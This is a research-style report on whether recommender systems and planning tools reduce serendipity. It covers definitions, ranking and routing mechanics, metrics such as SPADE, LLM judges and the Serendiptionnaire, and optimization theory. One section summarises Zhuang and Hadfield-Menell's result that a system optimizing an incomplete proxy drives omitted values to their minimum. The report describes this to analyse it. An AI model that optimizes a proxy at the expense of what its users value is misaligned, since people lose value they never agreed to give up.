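# Do recommenders and planning tools erode the serendipity that users value?

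## What serendipity is and how optimizing systems choose for people

Serendipity is an unplanned encounter with something that a person finds refreshing and enriching, such as a song in a genre they never play or a bookshop on a street they had no reason to walk down. Software now makes many of the choices that lead to such encounters. Recommender systems pick the videos, songs, products and news that people see, while planning tools (navigation apps, schedulers and, more recently, AI assistants) pick their routes, times and meetings. In both cases, engineers choose a measurable objective, typically clicks, watch time or minutes of travel, and the system optimizes it by making it as large or as small as it can. Serendipity is seldom an objective, and critics have argued since the late 2000s that people lose something valuable as a result.

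Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, drew this definition from interviews with people about recommendations they had experienced as serendipitous. The definition covers quite different experiences, as two examples from Binst and Smets's *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) show. Someone who needs an idea for a date comes across a candlelit bar in the neighbourhood while scrolling through Instagram. Someone reading Reddit for the news runs into a video about foraging for plants and mushrooms and develops a new interest. A system could be good at producing finds that meet an existing need, like the bar, but bad at producing ones that create a new interest.

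### Where the word comes from

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754 to Horace Mann, the British envoy in Florence. The letter's text appears in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016). Walpole had spotted a link between the Capello and Medici families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms, and he explained to Mann his private word for finds of this kind. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old Persian name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering things "by accidents and sagacity". One of them worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had travelled the road before them, because it had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse.

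Walpole did not count finding something you were looking for as serendipity. He also required sagacity as well as accident, meaning that someone had to be alert enough to make something of what turned up. Everyday use of the word has tended to drop sagacity, but it matters for software, which can supply the accident and has much less control over the user's alertness.

By the early 2000s, recommender researchers were using the word "serendipity" to criticize accuracy as a measure of quality. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker et al., 2004) pointed out that a recommender can be highly accurate but useless in practice. A grocery system that suggests bananas to every shopper will usually be right, since almost everyone buys bananas, but shoppers already know whether they want any. Suggesting the Beatles' *White Album* is even less useful, because most fans already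 own it. Herlocker et al. wanted systems to find the obscure garage band that a particular customer would love but would never hear about from a review or an advertisement.

### Novelty, diversity and randomness

Novelty means only that the item is new to the user. Herlocker et al. imagine a system that recommends films by a viewer's favourite director. A film the viewer had not heard of would be novel but probably not serendipitous, since a fan would have found it anyway. Herlocker et al. held that every serendipitous recommendation must be novel. Binst and Smets disagree, and they seem to be right, because a childhood song that resurfaces after twenty years can be refreshing even to a listener who once knew every word. They also separate the novel from the unusual, since a song can be new to a listener and still fit their habits perfectly, or be familiar and fall far outside them.

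Diversity differs from serendipity in that it describes a collection of items rather than a person's encounter with one of them. A home screen that offers a western, a baking contest and a football documentary is diverse even if the viewer finds all three dull. Researchers distinguish individual diversity, which is how varied one person's consumption is, from aggregate diversity, which is how widely all users' consumption is spread across the available items. The two can move in opposite directions. If a service persuades everybody to watch the same ten very different films, each person's viewing may become more varied while the total narrows to ten titles. Smets, Michiels and colleagues (2022) complain in *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* that researchers have very often equated serendipity with diversity or novelty, so a study with "serendipity" in its title may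 be about one of those instead.

Liang, in *Designing for Unexpected Encounters with Digital Products*, uses a music player's shuffle button as an everyday example of a random mechanism and describes serendipity as a process of making meaning out of the unexpected. Most shuffled songs have no special meaning for the listener, but occasionally one plays as their train passes the town where they first heard it. Chance helps make that moment meaningful, but the meaning comes mostly from the listener's memory. Random picks from a catalogue of millions would mostly be things the person does not want.

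### Designing for the unplanned

A system can be designed to produce serendipity even if serendipity has to be unplanned, because the designer does the planning and the user has the unplanned encounter. *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity* (Smets, 2025) makes this distinction using three terms. Intended serendipity is the value the designer wants the design to deliver, and to whom. Afforded serendipity is the system's capacity to make such encounters possible through the features the designer selected. Experienced serendipity occurs when the user comes across something interesting without planning to.

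Smets and colleagues note that library books displayed with their front covers facing outward lead to more chance finds than books shelved with only their spines showing. The librarian plans the display, but a reader who comes in for a tax guide and leaves with a history of salt still finds the second book by chance. The librarian can't guarantee that find, because it also depends on the reader being curious that day.

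The levels do not always match. Smets cites a bookshop arranged so thoroughly for discovery that customers could hardly find a book they already wanted. A music platform may introduce listeners to unfamiliar artists mainly to keep them subscribed, and the listeners may truly enjoy the discoveries. But serendipity is then a means to engagement (measured use such as clicks, watch time or streams), and the platform has a reason to drop it if something else keeps subscribers better.

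Smets considers the objection that, on this model, almost anything counts as a design for serendipity if somebody intended it as one. She answers that designers should compare what they intended with what users experienced. This is reasonable provided that someone does ask the users, which requires a way of measuring the experience.

### How a recommender chooses

Recommenders help users find interesting items in catalogues too large to browse (Kotkov, 2018, *Serendipity in Recommender Systems*). A large modern system typically works in stages.

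A recommender begins with retrieval, which cuts millions of items to perhaps a few hundred candidates. A common approach is collaborative filtering, which uses patterns in many users' behaviour. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) covers several versions. User–user methods find people with similar histories and suggest what those people liked. Item–item methods find items that tend to appeal to the same people. Other methods represent each user and each item as a short list of numbers and treat a close match between the lists as a sign of interest.

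Ranking comes next. For each candidate, a model predicts how the user will respond, and the system sorts by a score. In simplified form:

score(user, item) = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(finish) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company sets. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) describes two sorts of evidence behind the predictions: explicit preferences (ratings, stated interests) and behavioural history (clicks, browsing patterns). All of these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people value. Some systems then re-rank the list, reordering it to serve a further aim such as variety.

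Finally, engineers retrain the model on what users did with the items they saw. This creates a feedback loop, because the system learns from behaviour that its own suggestions shaped. For example, if the model gives jazz a low score for a listener who has never played it, the app shows none, the listener plays none, and the next version of the model trains on a record that again contains no jazz. The listener might have loved jazz, but nothing in the data would show that. Designers can interrupt the loop with exploration, which means deliberately showing items that the user may or may not like.

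How engineers judge a recommender matters as much as how it works. The easy way is to measure offline accuracy, in which they hide some of each user's past choices and count how often the system predicts them. Herlocker et al. called the usual methods "directly antithetical to serendipity". Suppose 80 out of 100 shoppers have bananas among their hidden purchases. A system that suggests bananas to everyone is right for 80 per cent of them. A system that suggests a frozen dish the shopper would have loved but had never come across scores zero, because the dish is not in the record.

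Herlocker et al. also described a remedy, dividing the probability that this user will like an item by the probability that an average user will, and ranking items by the ratio. If a customer has an 80 per cent chance of liking the *White Album* and the average customer has a 75 per cent chance, the ratio is about 1.07. A garage band with a 30 per cent chance for this customer and a 2 per cent chance for the average one has a ratio of 15, so it ranks first. The customer will probably dislike the band, though, so the method produces more surprising recommendations but also more that users dislike.

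The more expensive way to evaluate a change is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is very likely an effect of the change. This is much better evidence than offline accuracy because people are responding to what the new version shows them. But the test measures only the outcomes the company chose to record, and only while it runs. Two weeks of clicks, for example, cannot show that a user came to value a new interest a year later.

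### How route planners and schedulers choose

A route planner can choose a route without modeling the user's taste. It treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by stretches of road and assigns each stretch a number, usually the minutes it will take in the expected traffic. The best route is the one with the smallest total. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method, finds it without listing every possible route. It works outward from the starting point, always extending the partial route with the smallest total so far and discarding any worse way of reaching the same junction.

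Suppose the ring road takes 14 minutes and the street through the market takes 16. The planner returns the ring road because it counts only minutes. If its designers had subtracted three minutes from the market street's total for being interesting, that total would have been 13 and the planner would have chosen the market street. The same mathematics can therefore favor the market, but somebody would have to decide how many minutes it is worth.

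Schedulers solve a similar but more complex problem. The software assigns people, rooms and times subject to fixed rules, such as no double booking and nothing outside working hours. For each possible timetable, it adds up penalties for idle gaps, late finishes or travel between sites, and it searches for the timetable with the lowest total it can find. A twenty-minute gap between meetings counts as waste, even if people used to run into each other by the coffee machine during that time.

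AI assistants, by contrast, may have no single written-down objective to inspect. One that plans a weekend works from the user's request and whatever its training favoured, and it may use a recommender or a route planner for parts of the job. VUB, the Brussels university where Smets works, says she studies both urban and digital systems, and that algorithms which prioritize efficiency and personalization make chance encounters less likely in both.

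### The worry, and what would settle it

The best-known version of the worry comes from Eli Pariser, an activist and the board president of the advocacy group MoveOn.org. Penguin Random House's *The Filter Bubble*, the publisher's summary of his 2011 book, begins its argument with Google's move in December 2009 to customize search results for every user. Pariser compared results with a friend and found them almost entirely different. He called the outcome a filter bubble, a personal universe of information that filters assemble from whatever most compels the user to click. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he argued that what people will "Like" is a poor proxy for what they would like to see, let alone what they need to see. He was especially troubled that the filtering was mostly invisible. He also argued for variety, calling serendipity "a shortcut to joy".

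Pariser's main technical example needs some correction. He said that Netflix's mathematics was conservative because it favoured a film the viewer would rate four stars over one with an even chance of a five or a one, and he blamed root mean squared error, a measure of how far predicted ratings fall from actual ones. But that gamble averages three stars, so a system that sorts by expected rating will choose the sure four. His point does hold if the chance of a five is 75 per cent. Both films then average four stars and rank equally, although many people would be better off with the gamble because they can switch off a bad film after ten minutes and remember a great one for years.

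Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, had been making a related argument about democracy. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* (2009) reports his view that citizens need not only free speech but also unchosen encounters with diverse ideas, including ones they dislike. Parks and pavements supply these encounters, as newspapers and broadcasters did in the twentieth century. Sunstein calls such arrangements an "architecture of serendipity". He puts more of the blame on users than Pariser does. In a 2017 interview on Harvard Law School's website, he said that freedom of choice lets people sort themselves into a "Daily Me", but he declined to say that people were more isolated from diversity than before.

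Sunstein uses the word "serendipity" more broadly than this report does. An article that infuriates its reader may be good for democracy, but we count it as serendipity only if the reader finds it enriching. Sunstein's democratic argument would still hold if users didn't care about serendipity, whereas Pariser's appeal to joy depends on their valuing it.

The worry is justified only if people value serendipity enough for its loss to matter to them, and if the systems reduce it. People can say they love surprises but keep playing the same album, so both stated preferences and behaviour are relevant to the first condition. The mechanisms above explain how systems could reduce serendipity, but a recommender can also increase it, as when it finds the garage band. Only usage records and experiments can show whether systems reduce it in practice.

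Whether these systems reduce serendipity depends on what they are compared with, a point pressed hardest by those who doubt the criticism. Zuckerman (2008), in *The Architecture of Serendipity*, recounts a debate in which Sunstein praised the daily newspaper for building in chance finds, while the blogger and law professor Eugene Volokh thought most newspapers were so slanted that they were cocoons themselves. An article from Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, remarks that nobody talks about the filter bubble of the 1960s. Lorcan Dempsey, who writes about libraries, thinks the web offers many more happy discoveries than print did, and quotes the author Steven Johnson calling the joys of browsing library stacks overrated. Polimedio (2017), in *Social Media Is Corroding Our Democracy*, doubts that chance meetings across political lines happen very often offline, because like-minded Americans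 cluster together so much.

None of these writers offers measurements, but they are right that the answer can depend on the choice of baseline. A study might compare a personalized feed with the same app sorted by date, a list of bestsellers, a human editor's selection, or an afternoon in town without a phone. The feed could easily offer more serendipity than the bestseller list but less than the editor's selection.

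## How serendipity is measured, and why it often is not

Researchers measure serendipity either by computing a score from data the system already holds, such as each item's popularity and the user's past choices, or by asking users about their experience. A score is easy to compute, even for millions of recommendations, but it rests on the researchers' guess about what people find serendipitous. A questionnaire measures the experience much more directly, but it interrupts people, and they may not answer. Binst and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of studies compute a score, although most define serendipity as something a user experiences. A claim that a new algorithm raises serendipity is therefore probably based on a computed score and not on users' reports.

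### Computed scores

Most computed scores combine unexpectedness with relevance, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

serendipity(user, item) = unexpectedness(user, item) × relevance(user, item)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Relevance is usually a prediction of how much the user will like the item, or a check on whether the user chose it in data that the researchers held back. Unexpectedness may be the item's rarity or its distance from the user's past choices. If bananas have a relevance of 0.95 and an unexpectedness of 0.05 for some shopper, their score is about 0.05. An unfamiliar frozen dish with a relevance of 0.6 and an unexpectedness of 0.8 scores 0.48.

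Other formulas add the two quantities instead. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) describes one that gives relevance 70 per cent of the weight. With that formula, the bananas score 0.68 and the frozen dish 0.66, so the bananas count as the more serendipitous suggestion. Binst and colleagues object to sums because a very high value on one component can hide a very low value on another.

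Researchers also have to decide what counts as unexpected. *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that treated an item as unexpected if it was outside both the 50 most popular and the 50 most highly rated items. That cut-off is the same for everyone, although a film critic will know films just outside those lists and a casual viewer may never have heard of some films on them.

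Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, formalized a popular alternative, which compares the recommendations with those of a deliberately simple system:

serendipity(list) = items that are useful and absent from the baseline list ÷ all items in the list

Suppose a service recommends ten films, and its serendipity score is the share of those films that are absent from a baseline list and that the viewer likes. With a baseline of the most popular films, six of the ten are absent and the viewer likes four of those six, so the score is 0.4. With a baseline of films similar to what the viewer has already watched, five are absent and the viewer likes two of them, so the same recommendations to the same viewer score 0.2. Two papers that report 0.4 and 0.2 could therefore describe equally good systems, and a reader cannot compare them without knowing the baselines.

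Any of these scores has the main weakness of offline accuracy when researchers compute it offline, because an item missing from the user's record adds nothing to the score.

### SPADE

In *SPADE*, presented at a workshop in September 2026, Vente, Peirsman and colleagues try to fix the baseline problem by placing every item on scales of both popularity and similarity to the user's history. They point out that existing scores tend to use only one of these. A score that ignores popularity can reward a blockbuster because the viewer doesn't usually watch them, and a score that ignores history can reward an obscure thriller even though the viewer watches obscure thrillers every night.

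An item's popularity is the number of people who used it, divided by the number who used the most-used item. Its similarity depends on how often people combine it with the items in this user's history, compared with how often they would by chance. If 100 of 10,000 people watched film A and 200 watched film B, about two would have watched both by chance, so if 20 did, the films are strongly linked. SPADE takes the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and expected numbers, after adding one to each so that a coincidence between two rarely watched films counts for little. It then adds up the links to everything in the user's history and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1.

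SPADE then finds the Pareto frontier, the set of items that no other item beats on both popularity and similarity. These are the obvious suggestions: the biggest hits, the closest matches and the best compromises between them. An item's SPADE score is its straight-line distance from the nearest item on the frontier. Suppose the frontier has two films, one with a popularity of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.3, the other with 0.4 and 0.9. A third film with a popularity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4 is 0.81 away from the first and 0.58 away from the second, so it scores 0.58. Only recommendations that the user chose in the held-back data count towards the average, which stops a system from scoring well by suggesting obscure, irrelevant items.

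Vente and colleagues illustrate the result with a viewer who mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers but also chose *Retroactive*, a little-known science fiction film from 1997. It scored highest of the films the viewer chose. The film is a sensible candidate for serendipity, but the data show only that the viewer chose it, and they might have been looking for it or might have hated it.

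The main test covered five algorithms on five datasets. On news data, a recommender that picked articles at random ranked first on the baseline measure and last on SPADE. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Ge and colleagues, because Vente and colleagues used a version of the baseline measure that didn't require items to be useful. Random picks would also score badly on the baseline measure if it included that requirement.

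SPADE ranked the five algorithms in the same order as accuracy did on all five datasets. Accurate recommenders may find more serendipitous items, or the score may mostly reflect how many correct predictions a system makes. If the second explanation is right, SPADE adds little to accuracy when someone is choosing between algorithms. Vente and colleagues did not compare SPADE with users' own reports, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

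### Do the scores agree with users?

Where researchers have compared older serendipity scores with users' own reports, the two have matched poorly. *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) checked a range of these scores against feedback from more than 10,000 users. Scores based on a person's own history estimated unexpectedness better than scores based on popularity. But according to Binst and Smets, the correlations between the scores and users' reports of a pleasant surprise were small and mostly not statistically significant.

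Some researchers now use a language model instead, giving it a user's recent history and a recommended item and asking it to rate the item as that user would. Kang and colleagues compared such ratings with users' own answers in two datasets. In one, 11,383 users of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao each rated whether a recommended item was a pleasant surprise. The other has 2,150 answers from 481 users of the film site MovieLens. Kang and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

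| Method | Taobao | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four computed scores | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Three models averaged, with extra data | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The language models clearly did better than the formulas, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in users' ratings. Even that is probably too high, since Kang and colleagues tried every combination of models and extra data and reported the best result. For the MovieLens films, their "serendipity" rating averages three answers about unexpectedness, so a high correlation wouldn't show that the models could predict whether people were glad to have watched a film.

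GPT-4 and the other models in the test are old, and newer ones may well do better, though it is unclear how much better with the same information. A list of ten past clicks doesn't show that the shopper saw the same lamp in a friend's kitchen last week. Telling the model how curious a user was, according to a psychological questionnaire, helped a good deal on Taobao, but adding age, gender and broader personality traits did not.

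Raw accuracy figures for these judges can be misleading. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?*, Tokutake and Okamoto (2024) got just over 80 per cent accuracy from one setup on the MovieLens answers. But only 277 of the 2,150 answers counted as serendipitous, so a judge that always answered no would have been right 87 per cent of the time. In the 2025 study by Tokutake and colleagues, the best judge sorted items into "serendipitous", "neutral" and "not serendipitous" with 47 per cent accuracy, while always answering "not serendipitous" would have scored 62 per cent. A judge that always gives the same answer is useless because it can't tell one film from another, but there is little reason to trust a judge that scores even lower.

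Tokutake and colleagues then used their judge to compare six recommenders, and found that those built for serendipity did not consistently beat ordinary ones. They defended the judge by pointing out that its average scores resembled users' averages. This is weak support, because a judge can match those averages and still misjudge most individual recommendations, so the comparison deserves little weight.

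Part of the disagreement may come from how serendipity is measured. All three teams used the same MovieLens survey, in which Kotkov and colleagues distinguish eight variants of serendipity. Tokutake and Okamoto's rule counts 13 per cent of the answers as serendipitous, while the later study averages six questions and gets 10 per cent. Kang and colleagues use only the questions about unexpectedness. Researchers need a better account of users' experience before they can say whether a score matches it.

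### What users describe

Binst and colleagues tried to supply one by interviewing 17 people in Belgium between July and December 2024. They asked participants what interesting or valuable things they had discovered on services such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram, how they had come across them, and what they disliked about recommendations. They grouped the answers into themes and kept interviewing until new interviews stopped changing the result.

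They concluded that an experience is serendipitous only if it has three components, each of which can take several forms. The encounter must be fortuitous, for example because the item is surprising or hard to find. The content must be refreshing, because it is new, unusual for that person or a reminder of something they used to love. It must also be enriching, whether as a useful tip or a song that moves the listener. The opposites of these qualities are, respectively, anticipated, boring and "brainrot".

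One participant enjoyed both *Avatar* and the live-action series *One Piece*, and both were new to him. Only *One Piece* felt serendipitous, because he would have watched *Avatar* anyway given the hype around it. Another said that LinkedIn showed him relevant posts he hadn't seen before, but that he expected them and wouldn't have missed them.

The interviews also suggest why formulas measure serendipity poorly. One man discovered a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify's song radio, and he and his friends now go to a festival in The Hague every year. The genre fitted his existing taste, so a formula that rewards distance from a listener's history would probably have given the band a low score. Binst and colleagues distinguish this taste-deepening serendipity from the taste-broadening kind, in which someone comes to like something they would normally ignore, and a single formula is unlikely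 to capture both.

Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of experience exist but not how common each one is. The participants were all between 20 and 60 and mostly talked about large international platforms. People also remember a striking recommendation, such as the documentary that changed one participant's diet, far better than the hundreds they scrolled past.

### From interviews to a questionnaire

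Researchers who do ask users often borrow questions from ResQue, a general questionnaire about recommenders that Pearl Pu and colleagues published in 2011. ResQue has no question about serendipity. Its creators suggested using the novelty questions instead, such as whether the recommended items were novel, because they thought the distinction between novelty and serendipity would confuse people.

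Binst and Smets agree that the distinction between novelty and serendipity is confusing, but they reject ResQue's solution. A user who sees ten unfamiliar but tedious videos should report high novelty, even though nothing serendipitous has happened. Any study that reports "serendipity" based on ResQue's novelty questions has therefore measured novelty.

Their alternative, the Serendiptionnaire (October 2026), turns the components from the interviews into statements that begin "I encountered...", rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They developed it through 27 cognitive interviews in three rounds of nine. Each participant used a familiar platform, then filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud. When people misread a statement, the researchers rewrote or dropped it before the next round.

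Quite a lot had to change:

- Some people did not know the word "novel", and many took "new" to mean "unusual". The final version asks about "at least one item I had not seen before".
- "Hidden gem" gained an explanation for people with weaker English.
- A statement about content that "might have a negative impact on my life" went, because people applied it to bad news. One participant, who was paid in US dollars, agreed with it after seeing news about the United States. The news was bad, but it may have been good for him to know it.
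- Most statements about feeling empowered or capable struck people as vague or too strong, so only self-esteem survived.

Confusion over what counts as looking for something proved hard to remove. Someone who opens Instagram to be entertained and sees a funny video may say that they were looking for it, because they wanted entertainment, or that they weren't, because they had no particular video in mind. Binst and Smets advise researchers to specify whether they are asking about one recommendation or the whole session.

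The scoring avoids the problem with sums. For each condition, such as "unusual" or "intriguing", only the strongest answer counts, and the condition is met if that answer is at least "somewhat agree". A researcher decides which conditions define the kind of serendipity under study, and all of them must be met. For example, taste-broadening serendipity requires something unusual, something intriguing and at least one form of fortuitousness. If a listener strongly agrees that a song was unusual but somewhat disagrees that it was intriguing, the song does not count as taste-broadening serendipity.

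The work also led Binst and Smets to relax two of their earlier rules. An encounter no longer has to be unintentional, since someone who opens a music discovery app is looking for something, even if not for the song they end up loving. An enriching experience can now be partly unpleasant, like receiving useful bad news. The first change makes the questionnaire's definition somewhat different from Walpole's, which excluded anything a person was looking for.

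Binst and Smets call the questionnaire validated, meaning that people understood the statements as intended. That is useful, but only part of what a measuring instrument needs. Sixteen of the 27 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so a broader population may still find the wording harder to understand. Binst and Smets have not yet given the questionnaire to a large sample, checked whether people answer consistently from one day to the next, or shown that it can distinguish a recommender designed for serendipity from an ordinary one. It is also unknown whether high scores predict anything later, such as a lasting interest, or whether the questionnaire works outside recommenders, such as for a walking route or a chance meeting.

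The measure may also count experiences as serendipitous too easily. Almost anyone who scrolls through a feed will "somewhat agree" that they encountered something they did not specifically search for. If researchers ask about whole sessions, the fortuitous component may be present nearly every time, and the result will depend on the other two components.

### Why companies seldom track it

Measures of this kind are uncommon even in academic research. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) cites a review of studies from 2017 to 2022, the vast majority of which relied on a few metrics and on offline experiments. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) similarly reports that the dominant approach still treats clicks and similar behaviour as the truth about whether users are satisfied.

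There is little evidence from inside companies. The most useful source is *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022). It reports interviews with ten engineers, product managers and software architects at one Chinese platform in 2021, along with 20 users of such services. The platform recommends restaurants, travel and other local services. Its staff first tested each new model offline, measuring how reliably it ranked items that users had liked above items they had not. They then ran live tests of the models that passed, and used click-through and purchase rates to decide whether to release them.

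The staff did not think accuracy was enough, and several worried that users would get bored and leave. They could measure diversity by counting the categories in a list, and one engineer described a rule that the top ten items must cover at least three categories. They had no metric they trusted for novelty, which they understood as something new and exciting, so they left direct work on it for the future. The interviews did not cover serendipity, but it would presumably be even harder to measure, since it requires everything that made novelty hard to quantify and more.

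The users wanted what the staff had postponed. One had lived in the same place so long that she had tried most of the restaurants on her list. She said she might see something new, not buy it, and remember it the next time she wanted a change. Purchase rates would miss that benefit, so the live test would record the recommendation as a failure. This is one reason ordinary A/B tests often fail to detect the benefits of exploration.

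Companies can still measure serendipity by asking people, even though the platform's staff had no number they could calculate automatically from their logs. The Taobao survey collected more than 11,000 answers about pleasant surprises, and a service with millions of users would need only a small survey to compare two versions of an app. Suppose 10 per cent of recommendations feel serendipitous in the current version, and the company wants to know whether a new version raises that to 12 per cent. By the standard sample-size calculation, about 3,800 answers from users of each version would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

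A survey would have drawbacks. People who answer surveys differ from people who dismiss them, and a participant in the Serendiptionnaire interviews pointed out that you may not know until later whether something inspired you. A survey also can't score every recommendation as it happens, so engineers couldn't optimize for its results directly, as they do for clicks. They could still use it to check whether a change that raised clicks had made pleasant surprises rarer.

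## Theory: what optimization does to a value left out of the objective

A company that tracks clicks but not pleasant surprises is optimizing for only part of what its users value. The rest might improve anyway, since a recommender that gets better at predicting clicks could easily get better at other things too. Or it might decline, because the system can get more clicks by sacrificing it. Theorists have worked out conditions for both outcomes. Their models are fairly simple, and the results differ mostly because the theorists make different assumptions about users.

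### The omitted-attribute theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and has a machine optimize a proxy that includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and the person always prefers more of it. But the attributes share a limited resource, so once it runs out, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

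Their first theorem is that if the machine keeps improving the proxy until it converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose the machine had converged while some omitted attribute, say diversity, was still above its minimum. It could then reduce diversity a little, use the freed resource to get more clicks, and raise its score, so it can't have finished optimizing. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalize diversity, as long as diversity uses a resource that could produce clicks instead.

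Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of four scores, for ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the scores at 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being.

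Suppose the starting scores are 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality and 6.4 for each of the other two, a total of 18.8. As the optimizer raises the first two scores at the expense of the others, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the optimizer continues until the first two scores are about 7.1 and the others are zero, for a total of 14.1. A company that surveyed its users early on would have correctly concluded that the new ranking was an improvement. The total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put in the proxy.

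A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Serendipity probably can't fall low enough, since the worst a recommender can do is provide none. Users would then lose all the value they got from it, which may be a lot or a little. The first theorem is therefore the relevant one here.

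A typical recommender meets some of that theorem's assumptions. Its objective seldom includes serendipity, and its slots are a shared resource, since a slot that goes to a familiar hit can't also go to an obscure film. But its optimization is never complete, because predictions are imperfect and companies revise their objectives. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of change than for predicting where a real system will end up.

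The assumption most likely to fail is that the proxy depends only on the attributes explicitly included in it. People click on things that surprise them, and they may keep paying for a service because it introduced them to a favourite band. To that extent, an objective made of clicks and subscriptions already rewards some serendipity indirectly, and optimizing the objective protects that part.

How much serendipity an optimizer removes also depends on how much there was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a feed with a lot of diversity, so the optimizer can reduce it a great deal. A list of ten bestsellers offers very little serendipity, so a personalized feed that replaces it can't remove much and might well add some.

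They propose two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. For a recommender, this could mean fixing the share of unfamiliar items at its current level, which would require measuring that share. The other is to keep revising the proxy by optimizing the attributes that matter most at the moment, stopping before losses in the others outweigh the gains, and then choosing again. In the example, the designer should stop when all four scores reach 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

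### Ten slots

A smaller example shows how an omitted value can disappear and what might bring it back. Suppose a home screen has ten slots, and x of them hold exploratory items. Each exploratory item attracts less engagement than the safe one it replaces:

engagement = 10 − 0.3x

The user also gets something from exploration that engagement does not capture, and the first surprise is worth more than the fifth:

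true value = 10 − 0.3x + √x

The last column of the table also includes an assumed gain of 0.4 in later engagement from each of the first three exploratory slots, because people who find something new come back more often.

| Exploratory slots | Engagement now | True value | Engagement now and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 10.70 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 10.81 | 10.2 |
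| 3 | 9.1 | 10.83 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10.80 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 10.74 | 9.7 |

An optimizer that counts only present engagement picks no exploratory slots, and the value to the user is 10. Three slots would maximize that value, at about 10.83. But a company that tried three in a short A/B test would see engagement fall by 9 per cent and would probably cancel the change. Most of the benefit comes from the first slot, which raises the value to 10.70 and lowers engagement by only 3 per cent.

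An optimizer that also counts later engagement gains 0.4 and loses 0.3 on each of the first three slots, so it picks three without anyone having to define serendipity or ask users about it.

This result is fragile. If the company gives later engagement less than three quarters of the weight of present engagement, the 0.4 is worth less than 0.3 and the optimizer goes back to zero slots. The match with what the user wants is a coincidence. The optimizer picks three slots because the later gains run out there, and if they ran out after one, it would pick one. A longer horizon protects serendipity only as far as serendipity brings people back, an effect companies have measured in live tests.

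### Tastes that grow and go stale

Later gains of this kind could come from how tastes develop. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight, a marketing researcher at the University of Toronto, explains a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. According to Dolan's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (2026), the idea came partly from Spotify, which recommended songs Knight loved and then kept recommending them until he couldn't stand them.

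Knight assumes that a person's enjoyment of a style of music rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls, so a style can be too strange to enjoy or too stale. In an earlier economic model, listening to a style always makes a person enjoy it more.

His example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. Suppose an algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978. A listener who constantly hears disco rates it 5 out of 10, but would rate it 8 after a rest. The same listener gives hip-hop a 3 at first, but would give it a 9 after six months of regular listening. The platform tests hip-hop for a few weeks, gets a rating of 3 and goes back to recommending disco.

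Knight describes two ways for a platform to make this mistake. In the first, the platform models familiarity correctly but looks only a short way ahead. Over three months, hip-hop yields 9 (three months at 3) and disco yields 15. Over two years, hip-hop yields 180 (six months at 3, then eighteen at 9) and disco yields 120, if we ignore that hip-hop would eventually go stale too. A platform that judges changes by the quarter will pick disco even if its predictions are perfect.

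In the second, the platform treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlooks the effect of its own past recommendations. It estimates disco's quality at 5 and hip-hop's at 3, and as long as it keeps playing disco, its observations will match those estimates. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform's predictions are accurate only because it never does anything that would prove them wrong. Dolan reports that this platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero.

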